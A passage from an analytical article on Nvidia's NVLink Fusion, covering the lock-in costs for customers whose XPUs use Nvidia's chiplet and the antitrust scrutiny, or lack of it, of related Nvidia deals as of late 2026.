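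Customers can't easily change the network in racks that are already running, because each XPU has Nvidia's chiplet inside its package and works only with NVLink switches. A customer that moves to Ethernet for its next generation of XPUs will have to run two networks for several years, with separate spare parts and separately tuned software. Its AI models would move more easily, since programs such as PyTorch hide most of the details of the network.

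For a company building its first XPU, the time saved is probably worth this dependence, especially if a delay would leave it buying GPUs from Nvidia anyway. The trade is harder to justify for a hyperscaler with a working network and a large team of engineers. Amazon has both and still chose NVLink Fusion, but it also buys enough GPUs to negotiate terms that a smaller customer might not get.

### Competition authorities

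As of early December 2026, no competition authority appears to have announced an inquiry into NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's investment in MediaTek, Amazon's agreement with Nvidia or Google's with Marvell. American authorities cleared Nvidia's purchase of Intel shares in December 2025. The MediaTek bonds are less likely than that purchase to need merger approval, because they carry no votes and would convert into about 1.5% of the company.

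The closest known case concerns Nvidia's takeover of the networking company Mellanox, which China approved in 2020 on several conditions, including that Nvidia's GPUs keep working with other companies' network equipment. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia broke the country's antitrust law. The regulator did not mention NVLink Fusion.

A future inquiry would probably look at how Nvidia sells the technology. Giving scarce GPUs first to companies that chose NVLink for their XPUs could raise concerns, as could refusing to supply the chiplet to a customer that also used a rival network. There is no public evidence that Nvidia does either.
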